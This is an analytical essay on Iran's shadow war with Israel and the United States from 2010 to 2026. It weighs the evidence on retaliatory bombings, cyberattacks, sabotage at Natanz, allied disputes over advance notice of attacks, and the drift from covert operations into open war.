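*Hizballah and the Qods Force in Iran's Shadow War with the West* (Levitt, 2013) gives the fullest account of these attacks. Levitt, a former American counterterrorism official, draws heavily on Israeli and American intelligence officials, who had an interest in blaming Iran. But their evidence was good, because the attackers were careless. The bombs in the three cities were the same type. The man Indian police identified as the Delhi bomber used a phone number in India that had also been used in Tbilisi in June 2011. The operatives in Bangkok traveled on Iranian passports, and some partied with prostitutes, one of whom had a group photograph on her phone.

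The Indian part of the case is the most disputed. Delhi police concluded that the suspects belonged to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, according to Trend's *Cops name Iran military arm for attack on Israeli diplomat* (2012). Porter (2012), in *Police Case for Iranian Bomb Plot Based on Tainted Evidence*, argued that the police had built a false case against four Iranians and an Indian journalist. Iran denied any part in the attacks. But in November 2020 Thailand sent three of the Bangkok plotters home, just as Iran released Kylie Moore-Gilbert, a British-Australian academic it had jailed for spying. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Thailand approves transfer of 3 Iranians as Australian is freed* (2020), Iranian state television called it an exchange for three Iranians held abroad. Officials welcomed the men at the airport two days before another nuclear scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, was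 killed. Iran was willing to give up a valuable prisoner for the three men, though governments sometimes trade for citizens they never employed.

It is harder to say whether the attacks were revenge for the scientists. Israeli intelligence officials told Levitt that Iran's leaders decided to retaliate in January 2010, after Ali Mohammadi's death, and that they were more concerned about looking too weak to protect a physicist than about losing him. They assigned Hezbollah to attack Israeli tourists and the Qods Force, which runs the Revolutionary Guards' operations abroad, to attack Israeli, American, British and Gulf targets. Delhi police similarly traced the plan to January 2011, after the attacks on the scientists the previous November. The choice of weapon also suggests revenge.

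The timing suggests another motive. A Qods Force commander reportedly ordered the attacks for as close as possible to February 12, the anniversary of the 2008 assassination of Imad Mughniyah, Hezbollah's military commander. The Foreign Policy Association noted that Netanyahu seemed to favor this explanation in public. Levitt thinks the campaign was meant to avenge both Mughniyah and the scientists, and to warn Western governments against attacking Iran. The operatives had begun scouting targets in India and Thailand in April 2011, before the bomb that killed Ahmadi Roshan, so his death did not prompt the campaign, though it may have made them hurry.

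Americans were in danger too. In late 2011, criminals and Iranian recruits smuggled weapons into Azerbaijan and watched the American embassy in Baku. One plan involved snipers with silenced rifles, and another involved a car bomb targeting embassy employees or their families. Azerbaijan arrested about two dozen people. The plotters' leader said he had been told the purpose was revenge for the murdered scientists, according to Iran Times. If so, the plotters either didn't believe the American denials or didn't care about them.

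The deadliest attack came that July in Burgas, Bulgaria, where a bomb destroyed a tour bus, killing five Israelis and the Bulgarian driver and wounding about thirty people. Israel blamed Hezbollah, and American and British officials privately agreed. None of the countries where these bombs went off was known to have played any part in the killings in Tehran.

### Saudi Aramco, the banks and the Sands

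Attackers also went after computers. The table lists the three largest incidents that American officials attributed to Iran in these years.

| Target | Dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company | August 2012 | Erased data on more than 30,000 computers |
| 46 companies, mostly American banks | December 2011 to May 2013 | Disrupted websites on more than 176 days, costing tens of millions of dollars |
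| Las Vegas Sands, a casino company | February 2014 | Wiped hard drives and shut down email, at an estimated cost of $40 million |

A group calling itself the Cutting Sword of Justice claimed responsibility for the Aramco attack, which used a program known as Shamoon. According to We Need More Science's *NSA Acknowledges What We All Feared* (2015), Kaspersky researchers noticed errors in the code and thought activists were more likely to be responsible than a government. But the NSA's *Iran – Current Topics, Interaction with GCHQ*, an April 2013 memo that Edward Snowden later leaked, attributed the attack to Iran without qualification. The memo prepared the agency's director for a meeting with his counterpart at GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency. It was secret, so it was not meant to persuade the public, but it did not give its evidence on Aramco.

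The motive for Shamoon is less clear than some reports suggest. TimesLIVE's *Document reveals escalating cyberwar between Iran, US* (2015) says the memo suggests that Iran was responding to an attack on its own oil industry in April 2012. The memo says only that Iran had suffered a similar attack and had shown that it could learn from others. It doesn't say who attacked Iran or that Saudi Arabia was involved. Revenge is plausible because the attacks came four months apart and both hit the oil industry. If it was revenge, Iran may have chosen a partner of the United States because it was easier to hurt than whoever had attacked Iran.

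The evidence of retaliation is much stronger for the attacks on banks. The attackers flooded bank websites with traffic from thousands of hijacked computers until customers could not log in. They stole no customer data. The memo says that intercepted communications showed the attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector", and that senior Iranian officials knew about them. In March 2016, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians* named seven men at two Iranian companies that prosecutors said worked for the Revolutionary Guards. One allegedly earned credit toward his military service for his hacking. None of these allegations has been tested at trial, and The Iran Primer's *US Indicts Iranians Suspected of Cyberattacks* quotes an Iranian official's reply that Iran "has never had dangerous actions in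 cyberspace on its agenda".

The Sands attack probably had nothing to do with sabotage. According to the Las Vegas Sun, Iranian hackers began looking for weaknesses in the company's networks after its owner, Sheldon Adelson, made inflammatory remarks about how the United States should deal with Iran in the nuclear negotiations. The attack wiped the casino's computers, but the hotel key cards and slot machines kept working. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, publicly blamed Iran in his *Opening Statement to Worldwide Threat Assessment Hearing* (2015). He counted the attack and North Korea's attack on Sony as the first destructive cyberattacks by foreign states on American soil. Since Adelson's remarks were probably enough to provoke Iran, there is reason to be careful about treating every Iranian attack of the period as a reprisal for sabotage like Stuxnet.

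### What Iran learned from being attacked

The memo says that Iran had shown "a clear ability to learn from the capabilities and actions of others". The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015), which first published the memo, concludes that victims of cyberattacks can learn from them how to attack. The article also describes an earlier CIA scheme to set Iran back by feeding it false nuclear engineering data, which may have helped Iranian scientists.

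The memo supports a narrower claim about the cyberattacks, because its one example is Shamoon, which followed the erasure of data in Iran's own oil industry. It does not show that Iran copied Stuxnet. Flooding a website with traffic was a simple and familiar technique, and Shamoon erased office data without breaking any machinery. One of the seven accused men allegedly got into the controls of the Bowman Dam in Rye, New York, in 2013, where he could read the water levels but could not have moved the gate, because it was disconnected for maintenance.

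Iran could learn to erase data in a few months because that is much easier than breaking centrifuges. In Maschmeyer's terms, an attack like Shamoon is fast and does a lot of damage but requires little control. An attacker who wants revenge and accepts crude results can skip most of the work that went into Stuxnet.

According to the memo, there was no sign that Iran was planning a destructive attack on an American or British target, but the possibility could not be ruled out. Britain was therefore also at risk of reprisals, and GCHQ wanted a bigger share of the work. It had long pressed for a three-way arrangement with the NSA and Israel's Unit 8200 against Iran. The NSA opposed a general arrangement and agreed to cooperate on only one subject. The memo lists the disagreement as a "potential landmine" for the meeting.

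### Did exposure cause the escalation?

TimesLIVE says the NSA had acknowledged for the first time that its attacks on Iran's nuclear plants began a cycle of retaliation. That goes beyond the memo, which does not mention Stuxnet. Its phrase "Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" could also cover the killings or even sanctions. Still, the timing gives the argument some support. Neither fast16 nor Stuxnet drew any known response while hidden. Analysts exposed Stuxnet in 2010, and by early 2011 the press was linking it to Israel and the United States. Iranian operatives began their scouting trips that April, and the attacks on the banks began around December.

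The killings happened in the same months as the sabotage, which makes it hard to tell which one Iran was retaliating for. If Levitt's sources are right, Iran decided to retaliate in January 2010, five months before anyone reported finding Stuxnet. The captured leader in Baku and the police in Delhi both mentioned the scientists, not the worm. So Stuxnet's exposure probably did not cause the bombings, though it may well have contributed to the attacks on the banks. Those attacks became almost weekly in September 2012, three months after the New York Times described the American role in detail, but the attack on Iran's oil industry and new sanctions are also possible causes.

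Killing scientists also gives up the main advantage of deniable sabotage, because even if the sponsor stays hidden, the targeted government can't pretend that nothing happened. It can ignore sabotage it hasn't discovered and play down broken centrifuges, but it has to explain a dead professor in the capital. By the Israeli account, Iran's leaders acted because they felt humiliated.

The opposing view is that the conflict stayed limited because neither side wanted a war. Levitt writes that Iran and Hezbollah both insisted on deniability to avoid provoking a full military response. The attacks on the banks were a nuisance that did no permanent damage, and the most destructive attack on computers before 2014 hit a Saudi company. A British parliamentary committee's findings, which the UK government reproduced in 2025, also describe Iran as favoring proportionality and wanting to avoid full-scale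 war. The United States also held back. According to TimesLIVE, Senator Joe Lieberman was the only American official who publicly named Iran as the banks' attacker at the time. This looks much like the tacit collusion Carson describes, with the United States now the victim that preferred not to name its attacker.

This view seems right for the cyberattacks but fits the bombings less well, because their death toll reflects the bombers' competence more than their restraint. Levitt counts more than twenty failed attacks by Hezbollah or the Qods Force between May 2011 and July 2012. The Qods Force was in a hurry, assembled teams that had never trained together, and made mistakes. In 2011, its officers tried to have the Saudi ambassador murdered in Washington. Their agent wired a down payment of about $100,000 to a supposed Mexican cartel assassin who was really an informant for American drug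 agents.

If the snipers in Baku had killed American diplomats or their children in February 2012, Obama would have faced loud demands to attack Iran. Those deaths would have been reprisals for killings that Clinton had denied any American part in only weeks earlier. The United States could have been drawn into the war Obama was trying to keep Israel from starting, without an Israeli airstrike.

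## Sabotage at Natanz during the nuclear talks, 2020–2021

Israel paused its sabotage and assassinations in 2012, when the United States opened the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal, according to *The Scientist and the A.I.-Assisted, Remote-Control Killing Machine* (Bergman and Fassihi, 2021). The deal capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 percent and by most estimates kept the country about a year from having enough material for a bomb. President Trump withdrew from the deal in 2018 and restored sanctions, and in mid-2019 Iran began to breach the deal's limits in stages.

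Four attacks followed between July 2020 and June 2021, and Israel was suspected of carrying them out. By the time of the last two, President Biden had taken office promising to return to the nuclear deal, and the United States, Israel's closest ally, was negotiating with Iran.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2, 2020 | Explosion at the centrifuge assembly hall at Natanz |
| November 27, 2020 | Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, Iran's leading nuclear scientist |
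| December 2020 | Iran's parliament approves a law expanding enrichment |
| January 2021 | Iran begins enriching to 20 percent; Biden takes office |
| February 22, 2021 | Iran's supreme leader says enrichment may rise to 60 percent |
| April 6, 2021 | Indirect American–Iranian talks open in Vienna |
| April 11, 2021 | Explosion cuts the power at Natanz |
| April 15, 2021 | Iran's president calls 60 percent enrichment the answer to the attack |
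| June 2021 | Attack on a centrifuge parts workshop at Karaj |

### What the attacks damaged

The July 2020 explosion wrecked a hall where Iran assembled its IR-4 and IR-6 centrifuges, which enrich uranium faster than the IR-1s that Stuxnet attacked. *Israeli Sabotage of Iran's Nuclear Program*, a timeline from the United States Institute of Peace, puts the setback at months. Iran's atomic energy agency admitted that the blast might slow the development of advanced machines. Iran had a reserve of centrifuges to replace those Stuxnet broke, but the explosion cut off the supply of better replacements.

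That November, a machine gun on a parked pickup truck killed Fakhrizadeh as he drove to his country house east of Tehran. The gunner was more than 1,000 miles away. According to Bergman and Fassihi, the gun and its robotic mount weighed about a ton, and the planners had them smuggled into Iran in small pieces. A second vehicle, made to look broken down at a junction up the road, carried a camera that let the operators confirm that Fakhrizadeh was driving. It took a total of about 1.6 seconds for pictures to reach the gunner and for commands to reach the gun. Software corrected for this delay, the car's speed and the shaking of the truck. The gun fired 15 bullets and missed his wife, who was sitting inches away. The truck was then blown up to destroy the evidence, but enough of the equipment survived for Iran's investigators to identify it.

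It is hard to say how much Fakhrizadeh's death delayed Iran. Israel believed that he was still directing weapons work that Iran had scattered among several agencies after 2003. If so, his death removed the program's organizer. If the work had mostly stopped, as American intelligence had concluded, his death disrupted much less.

The April 2021 explosion hit an underground tunnel that carried both the main and backup power cables to the enrichment plant, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Iran nuclear talks are moving ahead, despite Israeli attack*. Thousands of centrifuges lost power while spinning at full speed. As with Stuxnet's slowdowns, slowing down could break machines that the blast never touched. Fereydoon Abbasi, the former nuclear chief who had survived a bomb in 2010, said the enemy had planned the attack "very beautifully, from the scientific point of view".

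Estimates of the damage varied. Iran's atomic energy agency described a "small explosion". Alireza Zakani, a hard-line member of parliament, said it had destroyed thousands of centrifuges and that the explosives had arrived inside equipment returning from repair abroad. Unnamed intelligence sources spoke of a delay of up to nine months. Takeyh judged in *The Natanz Blackout* that outsiders could not say how large the setback was.

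The June attack at Karaj, near Tehran, destroyed much of a workshop's stock of centrifuge parts. Iran restarted production in late August and had made parts for at least 170 advanced centrifuges by mid-November, according to diplomats cited in *Iran Resumes Production Of Advanced Nuclear Program Parts, Diplomats Say* (Norman, 2021). That is consistent with inspectors' figures in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Institute for Science and International Security, 2021), which show that Iran had just installed 166 IR-6 centrifuges in one cascade at Fordow and 13 in another.

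Iran often replaced broken centrifuges with newer ones that enriched uranium much faster. One senior American official called the recovery Tehran's "Build Back Better plan", after Biden's domestic slogan, according to *As hopes for nuclear deal fade, Iran rebuilds and risks grow* (2021), a New York Times report. But Iran was also missing its own targets. The December 2020 law called for 1,000 IR-6 centrifuges by late 2021, and in June 2022 *Video Walk-Through of Iran's New Interim Centrifuge Assembly Center* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) still found the plans for advanced centrifuges significantly delayed.

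Those delays are the best evidence that the sabotage worked, but they do not prove it, since parliament may have set a target the engineers could never have reached. Still, losing an assembly hall and a stock of parts within a year must have made the target harder to reach, even if each workshop reopened quickly.

### Evidence of Israeli responsibility

Israel did not officially claim any of the four attacks at the time. In 2023, Talbot's *Israel's Begin Doctrine* still described the evidence as circumstantial. But there was a lot of it, and much came from Israelis. After the April explosion, unnamed officials claimed responsibility throughout the Israeli media. Bergman and Fassihi's account of the killing draws on American, Israeli and Iranian officials, including two intelligence officials who knew the details of the operation.

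In a television interview in June 2021, Yossi Cohen, who had just stepped down as head of the Mossad, was asked where he would take the interviewer at Natanz. He said "to the cellar", where "the centrifuges used to spin", and added that it no longer looked the way it had. Ynet's *Marble bases and bombs* (2021) called this the closest acknowledgment yet, though Cohen did not directly claim the attacks. Later that month Netanyahu, by then out of office, boasted that he had refused to promise Biden advance notice of operations against Iran's nuclear program, implying that Israel had such operations to disclose.

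This was implausible deniability of the kind that Cormac and Aldrich describe, and it left Iran's leaders free to choose how to respond.

### Did sabotage push Iran to enrich further?

Parliament approved the enrichment law within weeks of Fakhrizadeh's death, and The Christian Science Monitor treats the subsequent move to 20 percent as a response to the killing. The assassination may have made the law easier to pass, but it does not explain what the law required, which reflected an older grievance over American sanctions. CGTN's *Iran could boost uranium enrichment to 60 pc if needed* (2021) gives the law's name as the Strategic Action Plan to Counter Sanctions. AFP's *Khamenei says Iran could boost uranium enrichment to 60%* (2021) reported that it set a February deadline for restricting international inspections unless American sanctions were lifted. That demand was directed at Washington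 rather than Israel, and Iran had been breaching the deal for more than a year before the killing.

The April explosion, which cut power at Natanz, looks more closely linked to 60 percent enrichment. Four days after the blast, President Hassan Rouhani called the increase "the answer to your evilness". But Iran's leaders had already considered the step. Seven weeks before the explosion, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, the supreme leader, had said that Iran "may even increase enrichment to 60%", according to the text in Iran Watch's *Iran to Increase Uranium Enrichment to 60% If Needed* (2021), and had mentioned nuclear propulsion as a possible use.

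The attack probably determined when Iran moved to 60 percent enrichment. The Vienna talks were making progress, and an unprovoked jump to that level would have made Iran look responsible for wrecking them. After the explosion, Iran could present the step as retaliation. Iran also used it as a bargaining chip, with Rouhani saying that Iran would stop enriching to 20 and 60 percent if the other parties returned to full compliance. Foreign Minister Javad Zarif threatened "a significant upward leap" in the program unless Washington lifted sanctions, according to Iran International's *Zarif Threatens 'Upward Leap' In Nuclear Activities*.

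Iran's response also got around the damage from the sabotage. A plant that loses centrifuges can't enrich as much uranium, but the remaining ones can still enrich a small amount to a higher level. Iran first produced only grams of 60 percent enriched uranium, but by November 2021 it said it had about 25 kilograms. USIP cites an estimate that Iran was two or three months from having enough material for a bomb when Biden took office. Ten months later, estimates ranged from three weeks to a few months.

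The attack at Karaj hampered inspections by destroying one of the IAEA's four surveillance cameras there, according to Israel Hayom's *IAEA* (2022). Iran then removed the other three and did not produce the footage from the broken one. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*, Iran turned inspectors away once in September and twice in October when they came to install new cameras. The agency argued that an agreement signed on September 12 covered the site, but Iran disagreed.

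In October, Iran told the agency that it was investigating whether "terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, "categorically" rejected the idea and offered to let Iranian experts examine the cameras with inspectors present, according to Arms Control Association's *Iran's Failure to Cooperate with the IAEA is Raising Tensions*. After so many security breaches, Iran had some reason to suspect any foreign equipment in a centrifuge workshop. It also had a reason to prolong the dispute, because it was making new centrifuges there while nobody could count them. The explosion gave it a pretext for doing so, which February's general limits on inspections had not.

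By the autumn, Grossi was warning American officials that his agency was "going blind" in Iran. This also made the sabotage harder to judge, because the inspectors' reports were less complete than they had been in Stuxnet's time.

### What Israel told Washington

Israel kept the Trump administration informed about its attacks. In late February 2020, Cohen presented American officials with a list of possible operations, including the killing of Fakhrizadeh, and an official at the meeting told Bergman and Fassihi that the Americans supported it. Iran's mild response that January, after an American drone killed General Qassem Soleimani, had encouraged both governments. Israel alerted Washington one last time on the morning of Fakhrizadeh's assassination.

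Bergman and Fassihi attribute the timing of the assassination to the American election. Killing such a senior Iranian could have started a war, so Israel needed American consent and protection, and it expected to lose both when Biden took over. They write that, in Netanyahu's best case, the assassination would also have ruined any chance of reviving the nuclear deal. Israel therefore had the consent of a president with less than two months left in office. If Iran had taken longer than that to retaliate, Biden would have faced a risk of war that he had not agreed to take.

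After Biden took office, Netanyahu ordered his officials to tell the Americans less. On April 11 the Mossad gave Washington less than two hours' notice of the explosion, too little time to assess the plan or ask Israel to call it off, according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu scaled back intelligence-sharing when Biden took office* (2021), which summarizes a New York Times investigation. American officials said this violated a long-standing unwritten agreement to give Washington a chance to object. William Burns, by then director of the CIA, called Cohen to complain. The Jerusalem Post's *Bennett, Biden face intelligence sharing gap left by Netanyahu* reports that Cohen blamed operational constraints and uncertainty about when the attack would happen. Other Israelis said that Americans had leaked information about earlier operations, which American officials denied.

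The allies disagreed about what they had promised each other. When their officials met for talks on Iran two days after the explosion, the Americans complained about operations Israel had not fully disclosed, and the Israelis complained that the Americans were hiding what they had offered Iran in Vienna. Axios' *U.S.-Israel tensions build as Iran talks progress* (2021) quotes an Israeli official as saying that the explosion "was not a surprise for the Americans," although they had received only two hours' notice.

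In March, Israel's foreign minister had publicly agreed with Secretary of State Antony Blinken on a "no surprises" policy on the nuclear talks, and Netanyahu had not objected. The Americans later cited this understanding when they complained about Natanz. Yet in June, Axios' *Netanyahu attacks Lapid for Israel's "no surprises" agreement with U.S* (2021) quoted Netanyahu as saying he had told Biden he would act "without any obligation for prior notice". It was unclear whether an agreement about the talks also covered sabotage during them, and because nothing was in writing, each side could interpret it differently.

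Washington also had few ways to punish the breach. Iranian counterintelligence had destroyed most of the CIA's network of informers in the country, and Israel's spies had filled the gap, according to a New York Times investigation quoted in Grunberg's *Shadow war*. A threat to withhold support would have carried less weight because Washington depended on Israel for information about the program it was negotiating over.

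Naftali Bennett, who replaced Netanyahu in June 2021, was more open with Washington. Israel consulted the United States before attacking Karaj about ten days into the new government, and again before striking a missile base in September. The White House praised Bennett's transparency. Netanyahu called the practice "an invitation to thwart any significant operation", according to The Times of Israel's *Netanyahu* (2021). Both attacks went ahead, which seems to count against his warning, but an operation that Washington talked Israel out of would probably have stayed secret.

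### Who answers for an ally's sabotage

According to Bose and Mohammed's *U.S. Denies Involvement in Iran Nuclear Site Incident*, the White House said that the United States "was not involved in any manner" in the April explosion and would not discuss whether Israel was. It neither praised nor condemned the attack. Praise could have ended the Vienna talks, and condemnation would have implied that Israel was guilty and caused a public quarrel with it.

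Zarif wrote to the UN secretary-general that any power that knew of the attack or acquiesced in it "must also be held accountable as an accomplice to this war crime", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian FM calls cyberattack on Natanz a war crime, nuclear terrorism*. By that standard, two hours' notice was the worst amount for the United States to receive. It was enough to make Washington an accomplice and keep its denial from being complete, but too little for it to do anything about the attack.

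Consultation of the kind Bennett offered gives the stronger partner a chance to object. But if the attack goes ahead, that partner bears more of the blame, because it knew about the attack and had time to stop it.

Some Iranians saw the explosion as a joint American and Israeli move. Zakani called it "part and parcel of the negotiations" and took it as a message from both countries that they would shut the program down themselves if Iran refused to. The American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, was visiting Israel that day, which made this easy to believe, as The Intercept (2021) noted. A week later, someone fired five rockets at a base in Iraq that housed American contractors. Militias backed by Iran often launched such attacks, so this one may have had nothing to do with Natanz.

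It is uncertain whether Israel meant to disrupt the talks. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group told The Christian Science Monitor that the attack was an attempt to sabotage the talks, or at least to deprive Iran of leverage. But if Zakani was right about how the explosives got in, the planning must have started before the talks did. Cohen said that even the Mossad had not been sure of the date, though Israel could still have delayed the attack.

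The talks continued after the April explosion because Iran's leaders chose to treat Israel and the United States separately, and Washington had little influence over that choice. Zarif said that Iran would "not fall into their trap", and Khamenei overruled hard-liners who wanted the negotiators to come home. By June the agreement was "largely complete", according to an American official. Iran then stalled until its presidential election, and the winner, Ebrahim Raisi, would not accept the terms.

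### The quarrel over whether it helped

By late 2021 the disagreement had shifted from advance notice of attacks to whether the attacks worked. American officials warned the Israelis that repeated attacks on nuclear sites might be "tactically satisfying" but were ultimately counterproductive, because Iran kept rebuilding with better equipment. The Israelis replied that they had no intention of letting up. In November the new head of the Mossad publicly promised that Iran would never have nuclear weapons, according to The New Arab's *Israel consulted with US before attacking Iranian sites, NYT reports* (2021).

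Amos Yadlin, a former head of Israeli military intelligence, had made a more careful case for sabotage that April in *Israel's Shadow War With Iran Doesn't Have to Strain Relations* (Yadlin, 2021). He argued that Iran was expanding its program to make Washington desperate for a deal. Setting the program back would reduce that pressure while sanctions kept Iran in need of relief, so sabotage could get the Americans better terms. He called the damage at Natanz "a speed bump, not a brick wall" and wanted the two countries to agree on red lines and plan such operations jointly. Vaez argued that sanctions and sabotage only led Iran to expand the program further. But he conceded that the attacks showed how deeply Israeli intelligence had penetrated the program, so Iran would probably be stopped if it tried to rush to a bomb.

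Events in 2021 favored Vaez's view of leverage. If the explosion eased any pressure on Washington, it did so only briefly, because Iran created new pressure within days by starting to enrich uranium to 60 percent. This is not entirely fair to Yadlin, who was defending a coordinated strategy that the allies never adopted, and Iran might have reached 60 percent that year anyway. But his argument depends on sabotage removing bargaining chips faster than the target can create new ones.

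The New Arab reported that Israel was worried the United States would reach an agreement with Iran and then try to block further sabotage. US officials were considering an interim deal partly because it might hold off an Israeli bombing campaign. Obama had continued Stuxnet for much the same reason twelve years earlier, when Biden was his vice president. Israel's sabotage, however, made Biden's diplomacy with Iran harder.

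## From covert campaign to open war, 2025–2026

American officials had hoped that Stuxnet would keep Israel from bombing Natanz. But on June 13, 2025, fifteen years after Stuxnet was discovered, Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, including Natanz, as well as its missile forces, scientists and military leaders. Nine days later the United States bombed the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and hit tunnels at Esfahan that probably held enriched uranium. A ceasefire ended that war after twelve days. On February 28, 2026, Israel and the United States attacked Iran together and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei.

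The covert campaign did not replace open war. It may have delayed the war by slowing Iran down or keeping Israel patient. It may also have helped bring it about, by putting agents and weapons in place or by pushing Iran toward the capabilities that provoked the attack. Both could be true, since an operation that delays a war by a few years can also leave behind a network that is useful once the war begins.

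### Weapons hidden inside Iran

Israeli officials said after the June 2025 attack that the Mossad had smuggled drones and guided weapons into Iran and hidden them near Tehran and near air-defense batteries. In the first hours, agents used them against the batteries and against launchers that could have fired missiles at Israel. The Mossad released video of the operation the same day. Israel had an interest in making the operation look impressive, because Iranian commanders who suspect every truck and warehouse are less effective. But the basic claim is believable, because the Mossad had reportedly smuggled a one-ton robotic gun into Iran in pieces in 2020.

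Israel kept its preparations secret until the attack began, then took credit. Its aircraft were by then openly bombing Iran, so it could no longer deny involvement.

This fits Rovner and colleagues' conclusion that sabotage works best in support of other instruments. Iran would have lost an air-defense battery whichever night the agents destroyed it, but destroying it while Israeli jets were on their way also helped the jets get through. However, the agents' attacks were closer to a commando raid than to sabotage as Rovner and colleagues define it, because a drone that hits a launcher does not degrade the system from within.

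The exploding pagers in Lebanon in September 2024 may have done more than any other sabotage to prepare for the attack on Natanz. Brewer (2026), in *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study in the Texas National Security Review, reports that the pagers and similar walkie-talkies killed more than twenty of Hezbollah's middle- and lower-ranking officials and injured thousands of people. Over the next two weeks, Israeli air strikes killed the group's leaders and destroyed about two-thirds of its rockets and missiles. Iran had long counted on Hezbollah to retaliate if anyone bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

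Israel also did much of the preparation for the war through open strikes. On October 26, 2024, after an Iranian missile attack, Israeli aircraft destroyed the last of Iran's S-300 systems, its most capable air defenses, and twelve of the mixers Iran used to make solid missile fuel. An American official told reporters that Iran was "essentially naked".

It is harder to say what the years of sabotage at Natanz contributed. They probably gave the Mossad practice in smuggling and recruiting and may have left it with useful contacts, but a spy service can build such a network without sabotage.

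### "Unilateral action"

On the night of the June 2025 attack, *Statement from Secretary of State Marco Rubio* (2025) called it "unilateral action" by Israel. "We are not involved in strikes against Iran," Rubio wrote, and he warned Iran not to target American interests or personnel. The denial resembled Hillary Clinton's in 2012 and made a similar omission. It did not mention the Trump administration's willingness to approve an Israeli attack, which Brewer thinks was probably crucial to Israel's decision, along with Israel's likely expectation that the Americans might join in.

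Israel had considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites in October 2024, but the Biden administration urged it not to. Hezbollah was badly weakened by then, and Brewer argues that Israel held back mainly to avoid a rupture with Washington that could have endangered American military aid, and less out of fear that Iran would respond by building a bomb. Israel attacked eight months later, when a new American president did not ask for the same restraint.

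For nine days, Iran acted as though it accepted Rubio's distinction between Israel and the United States. Its missiles hit Israel, but it did not fire on American bases. The United States then bombed the nuclear plants that were too deep for Israeli weapons, a job Leon Panetta had told Ehud Barak only the United States could do. Iran fired on an American base, in Qatar, only after that attack.

Erboğa (2026), in *Orta Doğu’da Karmaşık İttifaklar ve Sürüklenme*, a Turkish study of alliances in the June 2025 war, considers this a case of entrapment. Erboğa asks why Israel's patron was drawn in while Iran's partner, Russia, stayed out, and attributes the difference partly to the structure of international power and partly to the legal basis of alliances, since Moscow had avoided any commitment to defend Iran. The comparison shows that a great power can stay out while an enemy bombs its partner.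 But law can't explain much of the difference, because the United States had no defense treaty with Israel either. It is also not clear that Washington was unwilling. Erboğa cites Tongfi Kim's view that a war in which both allies see an advantage is not entrapment, and Trump regarded force as a useful addition to nuclear diplomacy.

### Rubio's explanation in 2026

When Rubio explained the second war to reporters on March 2, 2026, he no longer described Israel as acting alone. He said Washington had expected Iran to respond to an Israeli attack by striking American forces, and that waiting for those strikes would have meant higher casualties. According to ABC News' *Rubio says US struck Iran fearing it would retaliate for Israeli attack* (2026), the "imminent threat" he cited was this expected retaliation, which was imminent because Israel was about to attack.

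Jan, who relies on Snyder to read these remarks as a case of entrapment, also cites a Washington Post report on the briefing Rubio gave congressional leaders three days before the war. According to the report, the debate there was over whether to strike alongside Israel or wait for Iran to hit American forces first. On this account, staying out was no longer an option. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, drew the same conclusion, saying that the United States had "entered a war of choice on behalf of Israel", according to RFE/RL's *Rubio Defends Iran Strikes, Warns 'Hardest Hits' Still To Come*.

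One of the two assumptions behind Rubio's reasoning is that Washington could not stop Israel. Yet only sixteen months earlier, American opposition had kept Israel from attacking the nuclear sites, even though Israel had its best military opportunity in years. An American official who treats an Israeli attack as inevitable has already decided not to try to prevent it.

Rubio also assumed that Iran would attack American forces whether or not they took part. In June 2025 Iran attacked them only after they had joined the war, but this is limited evidence against his assumption. By 2026 the United States had itself bombed Iran, so Iran's leaders had much less reason to treat the allies separately. The large American force in the region was also an easier target than Israel. If Rubio was right about Iran, American participation in the first war had helped to remove the option of staying out of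 the second.

The administration soon changed its explanation. At first the White House promoted Rubio's remarks, posting a clip that drew more than 13 million views in less than a day, according to Jewish Insider's *Fresh Hezbollah attacks send northern Israel recovery not back to zero* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson repeated the argument. Then supporters on the right complained that Trump had let Israel lead him into war, and the next day Trump said that he had forced Israel's hand, according to Michigan Public (2026).

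Rubio had also given the opposing explanation in the same appearance. "This had to happen, no matter what," he said. Asked whether Israel's plans had forced the United States to strike, he said no, according to JTA's *Did Israel force Trump into war with Iran?*. Netanyahu also rejected the idea, saying of Trump, "You don't have to drag him into anything."

The two parts of Rubio's answer are consistent if Washington had its own reasons for a war and Israel chose when it would start, but an account by the Israeli journalist Amit Segal casts doubt on that explanation. According to Jewish Virtual Library's *The U.S.-Israeli Joint War on Iran*, Segal reported that the allies had planned a joint campaign against Iran's ballistic missiles for about June 2026. The date changed after the United States showed interest in a broader effort against the regime, which Netanyahu discussed at a meeting on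 December 29. If this is right, Rubio's own government had expanded the operation he called "an Israeli action" and had been helping to plan it for at least two months.

Segal's account comes from one journalist, and Israelis had good reason to deny that they had dragged the United States into the war. But it fits the American deployment in the region, which was too large for a government that only expected to be attacked. The talks Oman was mediating are harder to interpret. Oman's foreign minister said that a deal was "within our reach", while the American envoys reportedly told Trump that an agreement would be "difficult, if not impossible". An unwilling ally would have had a reason to keep talking and ask Israel to wait. Jan suspects that the alliance decided which policy won. The evidence points more toward a willing partner than a trapped one, although Trump's willingness also meant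 that Israel had no one to restrain it.

### An unfinished war

The 2026 war continued on and off well into the autumn. Pakistan mediated a ceasefire, and on June 3 Rubio told Congress that the American campaign was over, according to Asia News Network's *State secretary Rubio declares operation against Iran over, claims US achieved objectives* (2026). A memorandum that month provided for an end to the war and new nuclear talks. Iran then attacked commercial ships, the two sides exchanged fire, and on July 8 Trump declared the memorandum's 60-day ceasefire "over". According to Axios' *With Iran ceasefire "over," Trump shifts to battle for Hormuz* (2026), a war begun to destroy missiles and what was left of the nuclear program had become an open-ended fight over the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for the Gulf's oil.

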